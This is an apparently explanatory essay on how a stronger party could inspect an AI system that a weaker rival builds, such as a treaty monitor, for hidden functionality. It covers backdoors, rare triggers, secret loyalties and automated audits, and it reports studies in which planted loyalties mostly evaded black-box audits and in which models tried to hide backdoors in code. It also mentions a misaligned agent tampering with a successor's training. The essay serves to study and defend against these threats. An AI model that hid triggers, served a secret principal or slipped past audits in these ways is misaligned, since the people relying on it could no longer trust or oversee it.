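# Verifying Hidden Functionality in AI Systems Built by a Less Capable Party

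## The parties, the system and what can be hidden in it

Most people who rely on an AI system did not make it and cannot tell from the finished product everything it will do. Whoever trained it may have secretly added some behaviour. Security specialists treat this as a problem of integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise what a system does. The paper argues that integrity gets less attention than the two older concerns of information security, keeping secrets and keeping systems running. The problem is worse when the maker is much more skilled than the people who have to trust the result, because they cannot check the work. One proposed remedy is for the less capable party to build the system, or have it built, and for the more capable party to inspect it before anyone depends on it.

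Suppose two rival states, one well behind the other in AI, sign a treaty capping their missile launchers. They want a single AI system to examine satellite images, sensor readings and both sides' declarations, and to alert both governments when it finds a probable breach. Such treaties need new methods of verification. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving those arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). A few months earlier, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) had proposed a way to verify nuclear limits without inspectors on site.

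Both governments would have reason to tamper with a shared monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for the possibility that states would spend billions of dollars to subvert verification. A neutral builder would remove much of the difficulty, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says it would be extremely difficult to find or create a third party that all major powers would trust with such authority. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman said he thought the problem was relatively easy once the science of AI is textbook knowledge, because each side can then train its own adviser. He thought the hard case comes earlier, when one side leads and the other has little ability of its own to assess what the leader gives it.

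### Why nobody can read a model like a contract

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a long series of arithmetic operations. Software first turns the input, such as a satellite image, into a list of numbers. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum. The unit therefore computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the input numbers and the w's and b are the weights. The next layer does the same to these results with its own weights, and so on until the last layer gives an answer such as "launcher, 93%".

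Software sets the network's weights automatically. They start as random numbers, so the network's first verdicts are worthless. In training, the software shows the network an example whose right answer the trainers already know, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over a vast number of examples, after which the weights stay fixed. A language model is trained the same way on text, where the right answer is the word that came next, and its developers then train it further on conversations and rewards they choose. A builder with a limited budget would probably skip the first and most expensive stage by taking a base model, which somebody else has already trained, and adapting it with their own labelled images.

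The finished weights determine how the system responds. A lawyer can find the clause on launchers in a contract and know roughly what removing it would change, but no single weight corresponds to such a clause. A value of 0.031 in the middle of the network may help the system recognise launchers as well as roads, shadows and snow, and its contribution depends on all the other weights. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), nobody can confidently explain an AI's individual decisions or predict its behaviour in circumstances unlike those it was trained on. Shulman pointed out that most voters could not make sense of hundreds of gigabytes of weights even if someone gave them the files. Specialists who trace a network's internal activity can understand more, but they are still far from being able to list what the weights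 do as a contract lists its terms.

Banerjee and Aarne observe that a security tool can flag an altered line in ordinary software, because programmers write out its instructions, whereas a behaviour that a model learned from doctored examples leaves no such line. Readable code can still hide weaknesses, however. In Shulman's comparison with Windows, Russia or China could search the program for deliberate weaknesses and stop buying it after finding one, but their agencies could not reliably find every exploitable flaw in a program of that size. The treaty monitor would have both problems, because a good deal of conventional software feeds images to the network and passes on its alerts, and someone could hide a function in that software as well as in the weights.

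### What counts as hidden functionality

Hidden functionality is behaviour that someone deliberately put into a system and concealed from the people who rely on it, and that makes some difference to those people. Suppose the engineers train the monitor to greet them by name and never mention it. The greeting is deliberate and secret, but it isn't hidden functionality because it doesn't affect either government. An inspector who found it would still want to know what else the engineers had trained into the monitor.

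Someone other than the builder may add hidden functionality to a system. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, was trained on it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions.

Some behaviour looks like hidden functionality from outside but doesn't meet the definition. If the monitor mistakes a crane's shadow for a launcher because it was trained on too few images, that is an ordinary defect. If it refuses to analyse naval bases because an annex to the treaty excludes them, the restriction isn't hidden, since both governments know about it and can argue over it. Kwon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for loyalties in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They write that governance, market pressure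 and public scrutiny can possibly deal with a loyalty that a developer documents openly, but that a secret loyalty is designed to escape them.

Accidental bias is harder to distinguish from hidden functionality. A monitor whose training images came mostly from one state's territory may find more breaches there without anyone intending it. If someone chose the images to produce this result and didn't disclose it, the bias becomes hidden functionality, though the images and the errors might be exactly the same. However, Banerjee and Aarne rank ideological bias as the least worrying form of subversion because it shows up whenever evaluators ask enough questions about the subject.

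A model may also acquire a goal in training that no one intended, which researchers call misalignment. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that government agencies and their contractors should treat the models they deploy as possible insider threats, since a misaligned model can misuse access that it legitimately holds. Such a model might even conceal its goal. An investigator looking for a planted loyalty can begin by asking who would benefit, because the loyalty serves a particular actor, and in the treaty case there are few suspects. An unintended goal offers no such starting point, because no one chose it. A clean report, meaning an inspector's statement that it found no hidden functionality, would therefore not show that a system is free of unintended goals.

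Some cases are borderline, such as a censorship rule known only to the builder, who has trained the monitor to report nothing about one province. The motive could be respectable, such as protecting an unrelated secret, but both governments would still take silence to mean that the system had detected no launchers, so the rule is hidden functionality. If the builder had documented the rule, it would be a disclosed restriction. A builder might also tell only its own government, so any useful verdict has to specify from whom the builder concealed the rule. Asking about disclosure seems more workable than asking about motive. Banerjee and Aarne remark that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations.

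A flaw left unrepaired on purpose is harder to classify. Late in testing, a builder might discover that the monitor fails to detect launchers under a certain kind of netting, and buy that netting instead of retraining the system or telling anyone. Nobody put the weakness there, so on a strict reading of "put into" it is still a defect. It seems better to count it as hidden functionality from the moment the builder decides to keep it, because the builder then intends the behavior, conceals it and can exploit it. But the weights are the same before and after the discovery, so examining the system itself could not reveal whether the flaw was kept on purpose. An inspector who finds a serious blind spot has good reason to report it whatever its origin.

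Intent can stay unclear even when the behaviour is visible to everyone. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, leaves open whether anyone intended it. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody deliberately put the behaviour there and the episode falls outside the definition, although the effect on a user who relied on those answers was the same.

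The author of hidden functionality could conceivably be another AI system. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among their threat actors because an agent that helps develop its successor could tamper with the successor's training. If the agent copied its own misaligned goal into the successor, the copy would count as hidden functionality because the agent put it there, even though no one had authored the original goal.

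### Backdoors, triggers and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden function that stays inactive until something switches it on. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military drone that works normally until it recognises a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then malfunctions or fails to engage the target. The treaty monitor could have a similar backdoor that makes it miscount launchers only when they are beneath roofs painted with a particular pattern.

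The trigger is the input or circumstance that switches the hidden function on. It may be a code word that someone supplies at a chosen moment, or a feature of the context that nobody has to supply. For example, a coding assistant might introduce subtle weaknesses only when clues suggest that it is working on United States government software. Anyone who tests the system without the trigger will see it behave normally.

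A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, compare a model with a secret loyalty to a human spy, who professes to serve the public while working for someone else. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, created a small version in the laboratory by training openly available models of three sizes to favour one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved as a normal assistant. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations where a different politician stood to gain. On everyday conversations,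 the altered models' word predictions differed from the originals' by less than 0.006 nats, where zero means no difference. Auditors working from outside the models mostly failed to find the loyalty.

These are planted-behaviour models. Researchers know what is inside because they put it there, so they can use the models to test inspectors. The models show that a narrow loyalty is possible and fairly precise, but not how often anyone has installed one in a deployed system.

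The two terms overlap because "backdoor" describes when a function operates and "secret loyalty" describes whom it serves. Lamerton and Roger's models have both. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies cases by how wide a range of circumstances activates the loyalty and how much freedom the model has in choosing how to act on it. Cases range from a password that produces one fixed action to a model that weighs every interaction for a chance to help its principal, the actor it secretly serves, and chooses the means itself. A monitor with this broad kind of loyalty to one state would not need a trigger such as painted roofs. It could resolve doubtful images in that state's favour whenever the stakes were high enough and the evidence was thin enough for the error to pass as an honest mistake. The agenda leaves open whether present methods can produce loyalties this broad.

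### The two situations and what each party fears

The commissioning party has limited technical capacity, wants the system, and must decide whether to rely on it. The builder trains and assembles the system, and is either the commissioning party or a contractor no more capable than it. The inspector, the more capable party, examines the finished system and reports what it finds. In the treaty case, the weaker state commissions the monitor, its own laboratory builds it, and the stronger state inspects it. This is because only the stronger state has some hope of finding what the other might hide.

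How much an inspector can find depends partly on its access. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets it examine the weights and the network's internal activity. The parties may have to bargain over access, and Shulman noted that a state in the lead may refuse to hand over its weights because much of its leverage comes from them. A state that is behind probably gives away less by opening its model, though it still exposes its training data and anything that data reveals about its intelligence sources.

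Rivals who will share a system both have to accept its verdicts. The weaker state has fairly good reason to trust its own laboratory, unless the other side has recruited someone inside. It mainly fears the inspector, the stronger state, which might find a blind spot, say nothing and move its launchers there. This is the netting case again, with the inspector in the builder's place. The stronger state might also insert something into the copy it examines. The stronger state fears that the weaker one has planted a function that its inspection will miss, or has built a monitor too crude to catch cheating. It may also worry about what its questions reveal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists exposed secrets and capability gains for the other side among the risks of working together on verification, along with "verification backdoors" that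 a rival could insert to feign compliance.

The position is different when a client asks a strong outsider to check a weak local contractor's work, because the builder is then a suspect. For example, a small country's defence ministry might hire a domestic firm to build a system for sorting intelligence reports, then bring in a leading foreign laboratory to inspect it. Shulman warned that armed forces could discover, when a supplier utters a code word, that their systems now work for the supplier. Davidson and colleagues expect secret loyalties to be especially hard to detect where a developer has a significant technological advantage over its overseers. The domestic firm has no such advantage, and the laboratory is well ahead of it.

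But the laboratory will never use the system, so it loses nothing directly if its search is careless. The ministry has to worry that the laboratory will search carelessly, learn secrets during the work, or exaggerate the firm's faults to sell a product of its own. The firm fears that its trade secrets will leak and that an inspector will present an accidental defect as sabotage. The laboratory worries about damage to its reputation if it issues a clean report on a system that later turns out to have been serving someone else.

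## The argument for letting the weaker party build

The stronger state has the better engineers and AI models for building a treaty monitor, but if it built the monitor, the weaker state would then face the hard case that Shulman described to 80,000 Hours. He imagined a country or company that is behind in AI and is negotiating with the leader over safety standards and a share of the proceeds. It needs good advice about whether to sign, but the leader has the best AI adviser.

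Shulman compared this to the risk governments already take when they buy foreign software such as Windows, but he thought the stakes would be higher with AI. He said Boeing could conceivably sabotage the aircraft it sells, but would gain less from it than a company whose AI systems had become the foundation of a country's armed forces.

If the weaker party builds the system instead, it no longer has to do an inspection it isn't capable of, because its own people made the system. The stronger party, which is better at inspecting, does the inspection.

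Nobody seems to have worked this idea out at length. Its earliest statement appears to be a bullet point in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), a list of theses that Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first drafted in 2020. They discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between rival powers. They suggest that one way for two distrustful parties to gain confidence in such a bot is for the less savvy party to design it and the more savvy party to inspect and accept it. They add that this fails if the less savvy party cannot design a capable enough bot, but they do not develop the idea further. *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, an online reply in the voice of one of the two authors, explains that the treatment is brief because the document is the working outline of a book they abandoned. Any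 fuller version of the argument, including the five premises below, is therefore a reconstruction.

### Four ways to divide the work

If the stronger party builds the system, it will probably be the most capable one available, but the weaker party has to take it largely on trust. That can be acceptable when the technology is simple. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, but nobody can explain a large neural network that way.

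In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggested how a weaker party might still get some use from a system it doesn't trust. Following an argument is often easier than finding it, so the weaker party could use its own models to cross-examine the stronger model and demand evidence for its answers. The rules would resemble those of careful science, such as stating a hypothesis before the experiment and filming what happens. He mentioned a preprint from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Researchers had GPT-4 try to hide backdoors in its solutions to programming problems, then tested ways of getting correct solutions without letting a backdoor through. They made some progress but did not stop every backdoor.

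Cross-examination seems to suit advice better than monitoring. When the monitor reports a launcher, the weaker state can ask for the image and look at it, but when the monitor reports nothing, there is no argument to examine. A state moving launchers in secret would want the monitor to report nothing.

If each party builds its own system, neither has to trust the other's engineers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a state can more easily trust the people who develop its own system than those who develop one it shares with rivals. Agreement between separately built systems would also be good evidence. Shulman imagined left-wing and right-wing computer scientists each training a model to predict events accurately and getting the same answers, much as scientists of different religions agree about plate tectonics. But this requires both builders to be competent. If the weaker state's monitor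 finds a breach and the stronger state's monitor doesn't, the stronger state can blame the difference on the weaker state's poor engineering, and it may be right.

*Treaty-Following AI* develops a version in which each state deploys its own AI agents, all bound by the same treaty. The agents would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. This settles which rules apply, but each state would still have to find out whether the other's agents follow them, and the article acknowledges that such monitoring could expose sensitive information.

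Rivals may want one shared system because it can help hold them to a promise. A government that signs a treaty today may change its mind later, and the other government knows this. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) speculates that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the power to enforce it, including by military means. Bostrom and Shulman add that a treaty bot could apply terms that depend on judgement and are hard to write into a legal contract, although the parties would still have to bargain over the terms. The treaty monitor is a modest example because it only sends alerts, but each government knows in advance that the other will receive them.

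The idea of using a jointly built AI as a commitment is older than either of these works. In *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Merging lets companies avoid some of the bargaining and contract enforcement that trade requires, but makes it harder to get everyone inside to serve the whole company. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could do it by creating a third AI. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, gives this kind of merger as a reason to expect AIs to cooperate far more easily than people do. In online discussions of such mergers, the two sides typically agree on a design, build it in a place that both can watch, and then hand their resources to the new AI. The participants largely assumed that secure construction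 was possible and did not try to explain how to achieve it.

Watching a system being built is of limited use to a party that doesn't understand what it sees. Bostrom and Shulman say that joint construction fails if either side can't detect subtle "Trojan horses" introduced by the other, and a state that is well behind in AI probably can't. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests developing shared verification tools in the open, with large rewards for outsiders who find flaws. That would give the weaker state some of the expertise it lacks. This approach would probably work better for ordinary code than for weights, and neither government is likely to publish the satellite images on which it trained a monitor.

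Construction by the weaker party has a partial precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the country under observation may inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or it may supply its own aircraft for the observers to use. In the second case, the country that fears hidden equipment provides the aircraft, and the observers must check that it works. An aircraft is far easier to check than a neural network, since the treaty specifies which sensors it may carry and how much detail they may record.

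### What the argument has to assume

For the weaker party to build and the stronger party to inspect, with both then relying on the result, the argument seems to need five premises:

1. The builder can hide only what the inspector can find.
2. The inspector had no hand in the build.
3. The inspector reports truthfully.
4. The copy that the inspector examined is the copy in use.
5. The system is capable enough to be useful.

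The stronger state depends most on being able to find whatever the builder hid, since it will rely on a rival's product. There are decent grounds for thinking it can. A weaker builder probably uses methods that the stronger state's laboratories already know and may have used a few years earlier. The stronger state is also likely to have more computing power for tests and better AI models for the search.

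But a laboratory that leads in AI generally may not lead in detecting hidden functions. It can be ahead because it has more chips, data and money, yet not know what a particular weight does, and it may have spent very little on learning to inspect other people's models. The builder also has the easier job, because it has to hide only one function while the inspector has to rule out every possible one. For example, if a backdoor's trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible triggers. The builder can pick one in a moment, but an inspector who tried a thousand a second would need more than six years to try them all, and would first have to guess that the trigger had this form. Examining the weights might shorten the search, but there are proofs that, under certain assumptions, some hidden functions escape detection.

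A good record in trials may not help much either. An inspector might find nine out of ten functions that its colleagues plant in test models, but a builder who can work out which kinds the inspector misses will use one of those, and the detection rate against that builder may be close to zero. Auditors working from outside mostly failed to catch Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models, which began as openly available models that a weaker state could also download. An American agency searching a foreign program the size of Windows would presumably miss things too. So the premise is too strong. The stronger state can reasonably hope for some chance of finding a hidden function, and the question is how large that chance has to be.

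The weaker state's main assurance is that if the stronger state, which inspects the monitor, contributed nothing to building it, it had no opportunity to hide anything there before the inspection. But few builders make everything themselves. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that governments should want to know an AI system's loyalties without having to assume that nobody had inserted a backdoor anywhere along the chain of production. A builder that adapts a base model from one of the stronger state's companies gives the inspector's side an opportunity to insert one early in that chain.

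Truthful reporting matters less in the treaty case because the inspector is deciding about its own risk. Bostrom and Shulman have the more savvy party inspect the bot and accept it. If the stronger state finds a backdoor that the weaker state planted, it will refuse the monitor, whether or not anyone believes its reasons. The inspector's honesty becomes important when somebody else relies on the report. For instance, the defence ministry that hired a domestic firm needs the foreign laboratory to be frank about the firm's work. The weaker state likewise needs the stronger state to be frank if it hopes to learn about accidental blind spots in its own monitor.

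Both sides need the inspected copy to be the one in use. The stronger state worries that its rival will substitute another version after the inspection, and the weaker state worries about what the inspector might add. *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a question on an online forum, asks how any running system could prove to another what code it is running now, or what it will run in the future. One reply treats what a system is running as an ordinary fact about the world, which an observer could check by connecting equipment to the processor and reading its memory. That might work on the day of the inspection, but the monitor has to run for years, and neither government would welcome the other's equipment in its data centre for that long.

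A system with no hidden functionality is still useless if it can't do the work. Bostrom and Shulman mention this failure, and they think a treaty bot would need at least human-level general intelligence for many applications. A state that is well behind may be unable to build one. But counting launchers in satellite images is a much narrower task, and the monitor doesn't have to be the best in the world, as long as both sides prefer it to having no monitor.

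However, the further the inspector is ahead of the builder, the better its chance of finding what the builder hid, but the less useful the system is likely to be. The builder can improve the system by adapting a large base model, but it then depends more on its suppliers and gives the inspector a bigger network to search. *Building trusted third parties*, an online proposal for creating a machine that two distrustful parties can both rely on, concedes that its method fails if the technological gap is very large. It also says that a party with enough of an advantage would absorb the other instead of negotiating. Letting the weaker party build therefore seems to suit rivals with a clear gap in capability, but one small enough that the weaker party can make something useful and still has something to bargain with.

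### How much a clean report is worth

Let p be the probability, before the inspection, that the system contains a hidden function. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the inspector reports a hidden function in a system that has none. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a hidden function is present after a clean report is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

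The numerator is the probability that a hidden function is there and the inspector misses it. The denominator is the probability of a clean report, whether or not a hidden function is there.

Suppose that p is 10 per cent and f is 5 per cent, and imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 contain a hidden function and 900 do not. With a detection rate of 90 per cent, the inspector misses 10 of the 100 and correctly clears 855 of the 900, so 10 of the 865 clean reports are wrong, or about 1.2 per cent. With a detection rate of 30 per cent, the inspector misses 70, and 70 of 925 clean reports are wrong, or about 7.6 per cent. A stronger state that began with a suspicion of 10 per cent would then have learned rather little. If the detection rate were only 5 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate, a clean report would leave that suspicion unchanged.

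The result depends heavily on the initial suspicion, p, which nobody can measure. For a rival with a strong motive to cheat, p might be 50 per cent. A clean report would then leave a 9.5 per cent probability of hidden functionality at the higher detection rate and 42 per cent at the lower one, which few governments would accept in a missile-warning system.

False alarms cause a different problem. In the example with 1,000 systems and a detection rate of 30 per cent, the inspector raises 30 true alarms and 45 false ones, so an accused builder is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With a detection rate of 90 per cent, two alarms in three are true. An inspector who has found a trigger can demonstrate it to everyone, which should settle the dispute, but a dispute over a suspicious pattern in the weights would be harder to settle.

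### When hiding something stops paying

An inspection can also discourage the builder from hiding anything in the first place. Suppose the builder gains G from a hidden function that nobody finds and loses L if the inspector finds it. Hiding one pays on average only if

(1 − d)G > dL

or, rearranged, if d is less than G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 40 the threshold is 10/50, or 20 per cent. If the detection rate is higher than that, the builder does better by hiding nothing. The table uses these values, together with the earlier p of 10 per cent and f of 5 per cent.

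| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden function after a clean report | Builder's average gain from hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | +7.5 |
| 10% | 9.5% | +5 |
| 20% | 8.6% | 0 |
| 30% | 7.6% | −5 |
| 50% | 5.5% | −15 |
| 90% | 1.2% | −35 |

With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the inspection is weak evidence about any one system, but a builder who expects it should still choose not to tamper. If the stronger state has reason to think the builder reasons this way, it can start from a lower p, and a clean report then leaves less doubt than the table suggests.

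This is perhaps the best argument for letting the weaker party build, because it doesn't require an inspector who finds everything. If the stronger state built the monitor and the weaker state had a 5 per cent chance of finding a hidden function, the stronger state would gain 7.5 on average by hiding one. If the weaker state built the monitor and the stronger state had even a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden function, the weaker state would lose 5 on average by hiding one.

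*Building trusted third parties* also relies on deterrence. One party supplies a machine that copies itself, and in each generation the other party picks one copy to take apart and another to continue the process. The supplier can't know which copy will be taken apart, so by the proposal's estimate a dishonest supplier's chance of success halves each time, to 2⁻ⁿ after n generations. The proposal sets the value to the supplier at 1 for honest cooperation and 5 for successful cheating, so the expected value of cheating, 5 × 2⁻ⁿ, falls below that of cooperating at the third generation. An inspector of neural networks can't improve its odds this way, because every copy of the weights is identical and a method that misses a hidden function in one copy will miss it in the next.

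The 20 per cent threshold also depends on some generous assumptions. An honest builder can be penalised too, if the inspector raises a false alarm and everyone believes it. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a loss of 40, an honest builder loses 2 on average, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises to 24 per cent. The builder also has to believe that the inspector is as good as it claims. The inspector could prove this by revealing its methods, but that would help the builder evade them.

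The loss also has to fall on whoever decides to cheat. A state that can pass off a backdoor as an accidental defect would lose much less than 40. An engineer in its laboratory who secretly worked for someone else might collect the gain while the government bore the loss.

The gain is probably the hardest number to estimate. If a monitor only counts launchers, the gain from hiding a few may be small compared with the loss from the treaty's collapse. Shulman was thinking of systems whose loyalty the instruments of state would eventually depend on, and the gain from a hidden function in one of those could far outweigh any penalty the other side could impose. If G were 1,000 and L were still 40, the inspector would need a detection rate above 96 per cent for the expected loss from cheating to exceed the expected gain.

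## Testing how the system behaves

The value of a clean report depends on the detection rate. The easiest way to look for a hidden function is to use the system and watch what it does. This requires only black-box access, so the builder doesn't have to share the weights. In the treaty case, the stronger state would give the monitor images and compare its alerts with what the state already knows the images show.

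The simplest method is a fixed set of questions with known answers. An inspector can easily repeat it and use it to compare systems, but it covers only what somebody thought to ask. A builder who learns the questions in advance can also make sure the system answers them well.

Alternatively, software can search for inputs that cause trouble by trying one, scoring the response, and looking for another that produces a worse response. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such a search on a Chinese language model. The software tried one attack after another to find messages that would hijack the model while it worked in a simulated office. This kind of search works best when some failed attempts come closer to succeeding than others. It can't gradually close in on a backdoor that responds only to an exact password,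 because a nearly correct password has the same effect as a completely wrong one.

Some hidden functions might appear only when the stakes are high, so an inspector can also simulate a crisis. For the monitor, this could be a week of doctored images and invented declarations that seem to show a treaty collapsing. Petri, an auditing program for language models, expands short written instructions into long conversations with the model under test, and AI judges then score the transcripts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Petri's standard instructions mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, and so miss many milder behaviours.

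### An automated audit from start to finish

An AI agent can also design its own tests and change them as it learns. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how well this works on 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models' training discouraged them from confessing to these behaviours. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025.

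One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The agent auditing that model was told to identify the planted behaviour but was given no indication of what it was. The agent could write background instructions for the model, send it messages and continue the conversation for as many turns as it liked. With only these abilities, it rarely found the favouritism.

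The researchers then gave the agent an extra tool that made the audited model write what a user might say next, instead of its own reply. A second AI model wrote varied prompts for this. Many of the users the audited model invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up by posing as staff from different AI companies and comparing the feedback, which was reliably glowing only when it claimed to be from Anthropic.

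Each audit continued until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The agent then submitted ten predictions, and another AI model compared them with the true description. The audit counted as a success if any prediction matched. With the extra tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

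Across all the models, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with conversation alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. On the group of models that was hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22.2 per cent. The test was easier than a real inspection in one respect, since the agent knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because an agent required to make ten guesses would make ten even about an honest model. On the other hand, a state that leads in AI would have a much better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5.

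The agent's overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent when it could read summaries of conversations Petri had held with the model. In audits where it read them, it tested the model itself about a third as often, and in half of those audits it used its tests to check ideas from the summaries. But it did better at finding models that agreed with users even when the users were wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. An inspector should probably run several audits with different instructions and compare the results.

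### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a fraction e of all inputs triggers a hidden function, and the inspector picks inputs at random. One test misses the function with probability 1 − e, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If one satellite image in a thousand triggers the hidden function, testing 1,000 random images gives a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and testing 3,000 gives 95 per cent. In general, the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance is about three divided by the fraction of images that trigger the function. If that fraction is one in a million, the test needs about three million images. A computer could process that many easily, but to check the system's answers, somebody would have to know how many launchers were in each image.

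A trigger made of text can be far rarer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, sequences of ten tokens. A computer that had tried a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, less than one part in 10²⁰. If only one sequence works, random testing will not find it.

The formula also assumes that the function always operates when triggered and that the inspector notices when it does. If the function operates only 70 per cent of the time, as in Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models, the inspector has to multiply e by 0.7. The function may also be hard to notice, because a monitor that overlooks one launcher in forty could just seem a little inaccurate.

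An inspector who runs n random tests and sees no failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate e is below about 3/n. If the system handles 10,000 images without failure, that limit is 0.03 per cent. But the limit applies only to images like those in the test, and the weaker state controls what its territory looks like. If the trigger is a pattern on a roof, it might appear in none of the 10,000 archive images. Once the treaty is in force, the state could put that pattern above every launcher it wants to hide.

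### Guessing who benefits

A hidden function is there to help someone, so an inspector can focus on the inputs that would serve that purpose. If the weaker state planted a blind spot in the monitor, it presumably wants to conceal launchers on its own territory and needs a trigger it can produce there. Likely triggers include roofs, netting, vehicles parked in unusual patterns, and certain coordinates or dates. The inspector could start with pictures that show launchers, add one of these features to each, and check whether the monitor's count changes.

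Lamerton and Roger measured how much such knowledge helps in their models that secretly favoured one politician. They gave auditors five levels of information. At each level they tried five techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the beginning of its answer for it, doing the same in what looked like private notes, having it continue a text outside the usual chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 responses per model, or 150 in all. The table shows the share of these responses that revealed the loyalty in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights.

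| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician it favours | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

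Knowing the politician helped a little, but knowing only the condition did not help at all. This is mildly encouraging for the treaty case, because the inspector already has a good idea of who would benefit. Also, the rates in the table are per response, and an inspector may need only one that is revealing. At level 4, the model with 7 billion weights gave five revealing responses in 150.

The inspector would still have to recognise those five. Language models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions. An AI judge flagged 106 responses across all the models in the study, but Lamerton and Roger confirmed only 71 of them by hand. After this review, the unmodified models had no false positives at any level. But the reviewers had the advantage over a real inspector of knowing exactly which loyalty they were looking for.

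Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level. Up to level 4, its judges scored the altered and unmodified models about the same. At level 5, human reviewers found loyal behaviour in 40 per cent of conversations with the smallest and largest altered models and 50 per cent with the middle one. However, the smallest unmodified model, which had no hidden loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its conversations, apparently because it was poor at refusing extreme requests. The test would therefore be misleading for a model of that size.

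Comparing suspects helps only partly. At level 5, the researchers repeated the five techniques on the middle model, replacing the real beneficiary with four other politicians. The model appeared loyal in 18 per cent of responses about the real beneficiary and in 4 to 8 per cent of those about the others. Petri's scores also distinguished the real beneficiary from the others on three of four measures. But at level 4, when the auditor didn't know the condition, the scores showed no meaningful difference.

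An inspector who knew neither the beneficiary nor the condition could try every combination. With 20 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible conditions, there are 2,000 combinations, so running 20 conversations on each would take 40,000 conversations. If the inspector suspected a single beneficiary, the total would fall to a manageable 2,000. But the search can succeed only if the true condition is on the list. With so many comparisons, a few innocent combinations will also look suspicious by chance, so the inspector would have to retest any suspicious ones with new conversations.

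### Tests that the system recognises

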